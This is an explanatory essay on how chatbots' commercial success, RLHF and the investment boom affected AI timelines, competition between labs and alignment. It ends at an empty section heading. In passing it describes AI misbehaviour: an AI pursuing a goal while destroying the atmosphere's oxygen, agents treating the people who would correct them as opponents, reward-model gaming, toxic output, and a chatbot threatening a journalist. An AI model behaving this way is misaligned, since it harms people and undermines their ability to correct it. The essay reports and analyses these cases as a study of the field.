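# Chatbots' commercial success and its effect on AI timelines, the AI race and alignment

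## The good fortune claimed for language models and the cost set against it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text that people have written. Companies have sold access to these models on a large scale since late 2022. People who work on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, disagree about whether this was good. Many of them think language models are easier to align than the systems the field expected a few years earlier. Some of these people also think the models' commercial success attracted so much money and so many rivals that alignment researchers now have less time to finish their work.

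The disagreement stems from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Around 2018, the systems that seemed to point towards AGI played games rather than writing or talking.

### Agents trained to win

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk that updated his book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord named the systems that had counted as the leading work on AGI five years earlier. They were AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, and OpenAI's OpenAI Five. Their developers relied on reinforcement learning (RL): the system acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

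AlphaZero is the purest case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of a game and no examples of good play. It began with random moves against itself. For each position the network produced a probability $p$ for every legal move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. A search procedure then explored likely continuations and returned an improved set of move probabilities, $\pi$. When the game ended, the rules supplied the true result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network's numbers, $\theta$, to reduce

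$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong guesses about who will win, the second penalises move choices that differ from what the search found, and the third keeps the network's weights small. The training uses no human games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version played a hundred games against it without losing.

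OpenAI Five needed more help to learn Dota 2, a five-a-side video game in which a match lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to maximise the chance of winning, but they also rewarded things like collecting resources, and found these extra rewards important for successful training. They wrote the reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. The agent trained for 180 days spread over ten months, mostly against its latest version and sometimes against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

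A hand-written reward worked for Dota because the game has a winner. Most of what people want from a powerful AI can't be scored so easily, and a system that maximises a badly chosen score can do great damage while scoring well. Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to reverse the acidification of the oceans finds a catalyst that works but uses up most of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The game agents' skill made this more worrying. Ord describes them as "pushing inexorably towards victory no matter how the opponent tries to stop them". If such an agent had the wrong goal, the people trying to correct it would be its opponents. The game agents also had no representation of human values, and Ord recalls that it was very unclear how anyone would ever teach those values to them.

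### Models trained on human text

The first stage in making a language model is called pretraining. The network takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word (or word fragment) that could come next. Training then adjusts the network to give the actual next word a higher probability, reducing the sum of $-\log p$ for the actual next word over the whole body of text. This sum has the same form as the second term in AlphaZero's formula, but the target is whatever a person happened to write, rather than the result of AlphaZero's own search for winning moves. Ord puts the training text at something like a trillion words, including all of Wikipedia and a great many novels and textbooks.

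A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, but does not reliably do what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to address this in GPT-3. Human raters compared answers to the same request and marked which they preferred. A second network learned to predict those preferences, and OpenAI then used its predictions as the reward for training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

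In 2023 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this last stage had used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining for GPT-3, and an even smaller share for GPT-4. He said the model learns hardly any new skills from it, but starts to apply the skills it already had to the user's request. Yet the effect was large enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to those of GPT-3 itself.

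RLHF came out of alignment research. Paul Christiano, who developed the method with Leike and Dario Amodei, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he started working on it when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018. The method was meant to steer AI systems, but it also made them far more pleasant to use, which is one reason the safety and commercial questions are hard to separate.

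The older and newer routes can both start with imitation and finish with RL, so the difference between them is not simply rewards versus imitation. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, as did AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that copying recorded human play was enough for the program to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. The program then went through fourteen days of RL in a league of competing copies. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, this stage was meant to "maximize the win rate". It raised the program's rating from about 3,000 to nearly 7,000, above those of the professionals.

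AlphaStar and the early chatbots differed in what they copied from people and in how much of their training was RL. AlphaStar copied the way people move units around a map, which conveys nothing about how they think they should treat each other, and most of its final strength came from RL. The early chatbots copied a large part of everything people have written and were then trained with a small amount of RL. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that RL has become a much bigger part of how developers train language models. The alignment advantage may depend on how big that part gets.

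### A lucky method in unlucky circumstances

Leike gave the optimists' case in the 2023 interview. A few years earlier, he said, developers had seemed likely to reach AGI by training RL agents on a large collection of games. Such agents might have become very clever without any deep understanding of language or of what people care about. A language model can explain what a given moral philosophy would recommend, and people can tell it what they want in ordinary words. Ord adds that language models are not inherently agents, so the old scenario of a machine single-mindedly pursuing its goal does not apply to them directly, though he expected people to build agents out of them. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* goes further and recommends giving priority to AI systems built around language models.

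Calling this luck seems fair, since developers adopted text prediction because it turned out to work, not for the sake of safety. But having plenty of information about human values, from reading a trillion words, does not make a model act on them, as both Ord and Leike point out. Ord says the challenge has moved from informing the system about ethics to making it care. Leike, when his interviewer pressed him on the same point, agreed that understanding was only a first step.

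This good fortune may also be temporary. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's models are easy to make helpful and honest because they learn by imitation. It predicts that a later, more brain-like kind of AI will get its competence from RL and lose this benefit. On this view, language models give developers an easier period before alignment becomes hard, and it matters a good deal whether they use that time or rush through it.

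The reply to the optimists is consistent with most of this. It concerns the effects of language models' need for enormous amounts of computing power. Ord concludes that nobody can run an AGI lab any longer as a nonprofit or as a rich company's side project. Labs he describes as once "quite academic and cautious" came to depend on corporate partners for their computers, and the partners wanted products quickly and more say over the agenda.

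Some who think the field was lucky count language models' need for computing power as part of that luck, because it limits how many organisations can compete at the frontier and how fast any of them can move. If cleverness alone were enough, the race might have many more entrants and be much harder to predict. High costs can keep the number of competitors small and also give control of the field to companies that have to satisfy shareholders.

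Ord discusses racing separately from the shift to language models, a useful distinction because some racing came before chatbots became a mass product, so they cannot have caused all of it. OpenAI and DeepMind were already racing in the years after he finished his book, and Anthropic joined them before chatbots took off. He sees the size of the competitors in 2023 as new. Microsoft used its stake in OpenAI to go after Google's search business, and Google merged its two AI labs and set them to building language models for immediate use in products. He fears that such companies, which he thinks do not grasp the risks as the labs do, will push the labs into riskier releases, resist helpful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system looks dangerous.

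### From a useful product to weaker safety

The case that chatbots' success did harm is that it sped up AI progress and put pressure on developers to take less care over safety. A model that predicts text well can draft a letter or explain a programming error long before it can do a scientist's job, so developers can start selling it early. Sales, and the hope of larger ones, attract investment. Developers spend the investment on chips and data centres, which let them train bigger models and run more experiments, and this speeds up progress. Better models also sell better, which attracts further investment. Other companies see the potential profits and enter the market. Each developer then has reason to expect that its rivals will not wait, and may test a model for less time than it thinks wise, or drop a safety commitment that it made when it faced less competition.

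Each step from chatbots' success to earlier AGI could be weaker than it looks, and the weaknesses compound. Investors might have discovered language models without a hit product. Leike said in 2023 that it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later, but that the public would have noticed at some point how good the models had become. Companies may also spend the new money on serving customers instead of on training. If, to use invented numbers, all the extra spending since 2022 brings AGI forward by six years, and half of it would have come anyway, then chatbots account for about three of those years, or fewer if the other half would have come only a little later without them.

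Three claims need different evidence: that chatbots succeeded commercially, that their success brought AGI nearer, and that it made developers less careful. None of these implies the others, though writers on the subject often conflate them.

Company accounts can largely show whether the money came, but not whether it made AGI arrive sooner. In his 2024 talk, Ord thought it possible that language models would rise quickly to the level of the people whose writing they learn from, then slow down because they had nothing better to copy. Had that happened, a great deal of investment could have produced rather little progress towards AGI. Progress could also have come without the investment. Ord attributes the rapid rise to the vast supply of training text, which would have existed even if no one had sold chatbots.

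A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other level of AI will arrive, usually given as a probability by a date. Timelines can shorten for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Something may happen that brings the date forward, or forecasters may learn that the date was always closer than they had thought. Ord makes this distinction about climate change, where cuts in emissions lowered the danger, while better estimates of the planet's sensitivity showed that the worst cases had always been less likely than thought. Works in Progress reported in December 2022 that one projection, based on the computing power of the human brain, had moved its date for a 50% chance of AGI from 2055 to 2040. ChatGPT was then about a week old, so its revenue did not cause that change.

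Developers can become more careless even if the arrival date of AGI doesn't change. A company that cuts a month of testing to release a product before a competitor does, for example, takes a risk with that product. Ord's example is the chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023 to compete for Google's search business, which threatened a journalist over a negative story. But commercial incentives don't have to make a developer careless. Leike said that OpenAI had GPT-4 for eight months before releasing it to the public, and spent part of that time on safety tests. He also expected customers to choose the better aligned of two equally capable systems. That gives a company a commercial reason to fix the faults its customers can see, but a much weaker one to look for hidden faults.

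## Why chatbots could be sold before they were very capable

A system that often makes mistakes can still be worth paying for if the person using it can catch them cheaply. Suppose that writing a letter takes an hour and reading a draft of it takes ten minutes. If the draft is good, the writer saves fifty minutes. If it's useless, they lose ten and write the letter themselves. For a task that takes time $T$, a check that takes time $c$ and a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the model saves time on average whenever

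$$pT > c$$

With these invented numbers, a model that produces a usable letter one time in five is already worth using, ignoring its price, but only if the user notices the bad drafts. People can usually judge a letter by reading it, but checking a list of unfamiliar medical facts may take as long as looking them up from scratch.

Unlike a chatbot, a superhuman Go program hardly ever fails, but few people need what it does, and its developers can't easily adapt it to other work. AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself, so it needed exact rules and a definite winner. Answering an office's complaints involves neither. Developers would have to simulate the office's customers, decide how to score the replies, train a new system, and repeat the process for the next office. OpenAI Five spent ten months learning one video game. Agents like these brought DeepMind and OpenAI research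 results and publicity, but not a product that an ordinary business could use.

A developer can train a language model once and sell it for thousands of different jobs, because each customer describes the job in words. OpenAI began selling GPT-3 this way in 2020 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back.

Many early requests suited an imperfect model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a sample of prompts (the text a user gives the model) that OpenAI's contractors sorted by purpose. About 46% asked the model to generate text and another 11% asked it to brainstorm, while only about 18% asked for classification or question answering. There is no single correct story or list of ideas, and users can throw away a bad one. However, the prompts came from a web page for experimenting with the models,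 and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI's employees, so the sample shows what curious early users tried rather than what businesses relied on.

### Making GPT-3 follow instructions

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text instead of answering requests. When OpenAI's researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. Users could get around this by writing a prompt that the desired answer would naturally continue, usually by including several worked examples. Writing such prompts took some skill, and two of the researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for the best general-purpose opening text.

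InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI tuned with RLHF, was meant to make this effort unnecessary. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, choosing people who did well on a screening test, and trained the model in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning: the same next-word training as before, on a small set of chosen examples.
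2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train the network that predicts raters' preferences, called the reward model.
3. OpenAI trained the model from the first step with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

The reward model gives a score $r_\theta(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. For each pair of answers in which a contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, its training reduced

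$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the other, and large when the reward model has them the wrong way round.

In the third step, training did not simply push the score as high as possible. It maximised

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

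where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets its size. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a model that pursues its scores too hard will find answers that score well and are bad.

The researchers also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because the RL step had made the model worse at several standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. They called this kind of loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would prefer the unaligned model if the loss were large.

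OpenAI then tested models of three sizes on prompts from customers whose data it had not used for training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen opening text. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences. On tasks such as summarising a given document, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3.

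The supervised step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the reinforcement learning step took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.) The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was then a better use of money than training larger ones.

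This is good but limited evidence that alignment work made the models more valuable. Contractors' ratings don't measure how much customers would pay, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The smallest InstructGPT also didn't contain more knowledge than GPT-3, since this kind of tuning adds hardly any.

The tuning mostly gave customers control. The contractors judged InstructGPT's answers more suitable for a customer assistant, and found that it more often followed explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or less. A company that offers a model to its own customers needs this predictability because it will take the blame for whatever the model writes. But a model that follows instructions is not necessarily safe. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

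In January 2022, after more than a year of trials, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, a stronger successor to GPT-3, in early 2022. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team had already built a system that answered questions using web searches. They had noticed that people always wanted to ask follow-up questions, so they decided that the next version should hold a conversation. Google had built chatbots before this, but Schulman thought of them as more for fun, good at playing a character but not much help with a user's code.

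The chat format also improved training. Schulman said that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" was a confusing task for both the model and the contractors writing examples. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so the contractors' chat examples were more consistent, and the resulting model was too. The model also became better at recognising the limits of its knowledge.

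When it launched ChatGPT that November, OpenAI (2022) described how it had trained the model. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue, and then ran several rounds of ranking and RL. To show how ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT, it asked both about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

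OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and did not expect much from it. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, said the team had only added conversational data and adjusted the training a bit, so it didn't want to present ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). A widely repeated estimate for the next two months put the number of users at 100 million. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, the programmer Simon Willison distrusted that estimate because it came from a firm that measures traffic partly through browser extensions. He preferred the New York Times's figure of more than 30 million, which came from two people who had seen the numbers.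 Either figure would be extraordinary for a product that OpenAI had barely advertised.

By the end of its first year, ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users, and by October 2025 it had 800 million. Growth then slowed, which 문 attributes to competition from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025 and reached that number in July 2026. Growth has since picked up. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026.

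More than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, or about one in twelve. Faisal warns against comparing this with the 50 million subscribers OpenAI announced in February, because that figure left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI also had more than nine million paying business users then, so the fairer comparison is with roughly 59 million. Even on that basis, paying users have grown by about 70% in nine months.

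### Whether RLHF made the difference

Alignment researchers developed RLHF, so their work may have helped start the boom if RLHF was important to this success. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many of the obvious problems with cruder methods.

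Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove a bottleneck to commercial use. He also doubted that another lab would soon have done the same, because Anthropic was the only other lab to have set up RLHF since GPT-3, and it had many of the same people. The two men also disagreed about how much investment ChatGPT had caused and by how many weeks it had shortened the time to AGI.

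Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, whereas the earlier models were for developers, and had made it very easy to try. People had not realised how good language models had become, or even how good GPT-3 was, and they found out all at once from ChatGPT. He expected OpenAI would have had very similar success with supervised training on good dialogues.

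Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only change. ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model, which Schulman's team found quite good at helping with code, and new conversational data, which Fedus said made a big difference. But the InstructGPT experiment is some evidence against Christiano's view. Raters preferred the RLHF model to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, a substantial gap given that both started from the same network.

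But the supervised model in that experiment had learned from a single batch of examples, and a developer without RL could have done better. Schulman's view falls between the two positions. He told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to make something like ChatGPT. He said OpenAI could have come "pretty close" with several rounds in which people corrected the model's answers and OpenAI trained it on the corrections, though this would have taken real work. He added that this procedure already looks a bit like RL.

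OpenAI had already been selling something of this kind. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays the company's later disclosure that text-davinci-002, one of its API models in 2022, was trained without RL. OpenAI had trained it to imitate answers written by people and the model's own answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

Many people had assumed that the older model used RLHF too, because OpenAI's January announcement described RLHF at length and mentioned only in a footnote that the deployed models used a "slightly different" method. Commenters on *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* still disagree about whether the announcement was deceptive or just confusing.

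The disclosure supports both sides. It shows that OpenAI could sell developers a model trained without RL, as Christiano would expect. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, to developers in the same week that ChatGPT gave the public a chat interface. The modest interest in OpenAI's earlier models therefore doesn't show that the interface mattered and RLHF didn't.

Comparing the two API models directly gives some idea of what RLHF added. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested how accurately both classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, at 91.6% against 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about equal to the older model's accuracy with examples. The RLHF model was also wordier, averaging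 42 words when asked for one-sentence summaries, against 23 for the older model.

Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in the result, and the two models may have differed in more than their training method. Still, the pattern makes sense. A developer can put four examples in a prompt once and reuse it for every customer, but someone trying a chatbot for the first time just types a question. If RLHF helps mainly when the prompt has no examples, it would matter much more for a mass product than for the API business, and Christiano's judgement would apply better to the API than to ChatGPT.

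Average scores may also miss part of what companies were paying for. One offensive or deranged answer can do a large firm more harm than a hundred slightly dull ones. Habryka thought RLHF's main commercial advantage was finer control over such answers, and he later pointed to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed had been built without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained its model badly. Neither knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

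Christiano's other claim, that the public would soon have noticed language models anyway, depends heavily on GPT-4. OpenAI finished pretraining it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Christiano expected that release to close the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do, if nothing had closed it sooner. But Schulman recalled that the first tuned versions of GPT-4 followed instructions instead of chatting, and that his colleagues were so excited by them that they forgot about chat for a while. Those versions were sometimes brilliant and sometimes unhinged, and he did not think they were ready for release. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4 as an instruction-following model and sold it only to developers, the public might have taken longer to notice.

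## How sales turned into investment and computing power

Customers have paid for only part of the computing power that AI companies have bought since ChatGPT's launch. Investors, lenders and the largest technology companies have paid for much of the rest, because they expect sales to keep growing.

The table below gives three yearly series in billions of dollars: hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), chip sales and Anthropic's annualised revenue. Hyperscalers are companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, which for the largest technology companies now means mostly data centres and chips. The capex totals come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The chip sales come from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by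 12. The figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come from InterCapital and, for 2026, from Sacra's *Anthropic*.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capex | Nvidia's data-centre sales, quarter to October | Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | – | – |
| 2023 | 154 | – | 0.09 (January 2024) |
| 2024 | 241 | 31 | 1 |
| 2025 | 416 | 51 | 9 |
| 2026 | 777 | 108 | 80 (October) |

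The 2026 capex total is still partly an estimate, and the 2024 chip figure is calculated from the 66% growth that Nvidia reported a year later.

Investment rose well before sales did. Hyperscalers' capital spending went up by $87 billion in 2024. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of that year was about $87 million, a thousandth as much. OpenAI was selling more, but even in 2025 its revenue was only $13.07 billion. That figure, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Some of the new capital spending was unrelated to chatbots, but the rest was a bet on future customers, which looked reasonable because ChatGPT had a huge number of users.

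### From subscriptions to data centres

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow because it published detailed accounts in October and November 2026, before selling shares to the public. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. According to Sacra's breakdown, 21% of this came from subscriptions and 79% from customers who pay by the amount of text the models process. Many of those customers run agents, programs in which a model works through a long task such as repairing a large body of code. One task can require many calls to the model, so a customer's bill can grow even if the number of users doesn't. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas OpenAI depends much more on consumers.

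Fast-growing sales let Anthropic raise far more money while selling about the same share of the company each time. In September 2025 investors put in $13 billion for about 7% of the company, at a valuation of $183 billion. They put in $30 billion in February 2026 for about 8%, and $65 billion in May for about 7%. The May valuation of $965 billion was about twenty times Anthropic's annualised revenue, so investors were paying mainly for sales they expected later. In 2021, when it had no product, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round.

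Labs spend most of their money on computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. These include about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also lists up to $120.5 billion for computers belonging to SpaceX.

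Some of this money circulates among the same companies. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, rent computers to it, buy its models and compete with it. When a cloud company invests in a lab and the lab spends the investment on that company's computers, the cloud company's sales rise even though no outside customer has paid anything. So growth in cloud sales is weaker evidence of demand for AI than growth in what the labs' own customers pay.

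The cloud companies spend their share on buildings, power and chips. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the smaller buyers had nearly tripled in a year, so the hyperscalers' capital spending leaves out a large and growing part of the construction. By the first quarter of 2026, the boom had doubled American investment in computing infrastructure as a share of GDP, to 1.4% by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

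### How much of the money reaches research

Many of the new chips do not go to training or experiments. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10–15% at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance). The five labs with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Other chips served smaller developers or ran systems such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. Those systems have benefited from some of the same technical advances as chatbots, and Meta would probably have bought chips for them even without chatbots' commercial success.

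The labs also need computing power to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research share went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

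IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributes about 75% of the capex forecast for 2026 to AI. If frontier labs use half of what that buys, and devote half of their share to research and training, then roughly 19 cents of each dollar of capex goes to research and training at those labs. The three fractions come from different years, and the labs' share was probably under half, so the true figure could easily be lower. Still, total capex is so large that even a fifth of it supports a great deal of research. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, so even if the percentage used for research fell, the company would have had many times more computing power for research than before.

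### Whether chatbots changed the trend

If ChatGPT set off a boom, computing power should have grown faster after November 2022 than it would have otherwise. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives seemingly conflicting evidence on this. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of about six times a year in 2023, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about five times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with no obvious jump after ChatGPT.

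The two rates measure different things. Chip sales cover the whole industry. When a hundred million people start using a chatbot, someone has to buy chips to serve them, even if nobody trains a bigger model. Other companies that want their own chatbot also need chips. Together, these purchases can make sales surge within a few quarters.

Training compute concerns only the few largest training runs, which used a tiny share of the world's chips in 2020. A developer could train a model with five times as much computation by renting more existing chips or running them for longer, even if chip sales did not grow. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated that a model 570 times the size of GPT-3 would occupy 83,000 chips for a year, or 0.2% of those that reached data centres annually. They thought their count of chips was too high, but even if it was ten times too high, the model would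 need only about 2% of the annual supply.

The steady growth in training compute may have had different causes at different times. Early on, a lab could multiply its compute by five because it was starting from so little. After several years, the same growth rate required whole data centres, which companies had built partly because of the chatbot boom. The trend would be unbroken whether chatbots had prevented an imminent slowdown or training had never depended on them, so the trend alone can't show which is true.

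A moderate change in the growth rate could also be hard to detect, because developers often keep their training compute secret and Epoch AI has only limited data on the leading closed models since early 2025. If the true rate had risen from fourfold to sixfold a year, a single trend line through all the years might still fit fairly well.

The surge in chip sales is better evidence that chatbots mattered, though other things happened at the same time, such as the launch of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, while performance per dollar stayed nearly flat until the middle of 2024. Most of the surge must therefore have come from extra spending rather than from buyers getting more computing power for the same money.

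According to Vanguard's figures, capex grew about 28% a year in the period before ChatGPT (2020 to 2022) and about 49% a year in the period after (2022 to 2026). At the earlier rate, it would have reached about $427 billion in 2026 rather than the actual figure of about $777 billion. Capex fell slightly in 2023, was still below the earlier trend's $260 billion in 2024, and overtook that trend only in 2025.

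Chatbots seem to have changed what the big companies bought before they changed how much they spent. In 2023 the companies could buy many more AI chips by cutting back on other equipment and construction. By 2025 such cuts could no longer cover the growth in AI spending, so total budgets had to rise. The comparison with 2020 to 2022 is crude because online services grew unusually fast during the pandemic. If the underlying trend was slower than in those years, the AI boom had a larger effect than the comparison suggests.

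### A forecast that growth would soon slow

Ten months before ChatGPT's launch, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow because nobody would pay for it. They started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and asked what would happen if that rate continued.

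Renting Google's AI chips cost about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million if the chips had run at full speed. No developer achieves that, so about $4.6 million is more realistic. The trend implied that a single model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, $3.5 billion by October 2022 (as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory), about $13.25 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

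Cheaper chips would have made little difference. If the computation available for a dollar had doubled every two years, a model on the trend would have cost as much as the entire American GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. The supply of chips was also a limit, since by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Developers also had to split the largest models across thousands of chips, which spent much of their time passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

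A doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation each year by

$$2^{12/3.4} \approx 11.5$$

Training compute has actually grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, that multiplies it by about 3,000, whereas growth of 11.5 times a year would multiply it by about 200,000. The forecast was right about the faster rate, which did not return even during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

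The slowdown had probably begun before chatbots could have affected it. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days in 2020, well below the 20,000 expected from the trend. Lohn and Musser cited this gap as a sign that growth was already slowing. The old trend is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Their forecast of spending was much further off. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on training one model as the search for the Higgs boson cost. Training a single model may still cost less than that. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, nearly four times the cost of the Higgs search. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

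Lohn and Musser were wrong about money partly because they saw commercial products as an alternative to training larger models. OpenAI had begun selling Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, and they suggested that the company was adapting its existing model for sale instead of training a much bigger one. They expected more developers to turn from very large models to specific applications, but developers paid for larger models by selling applications.

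### Growth without revenue

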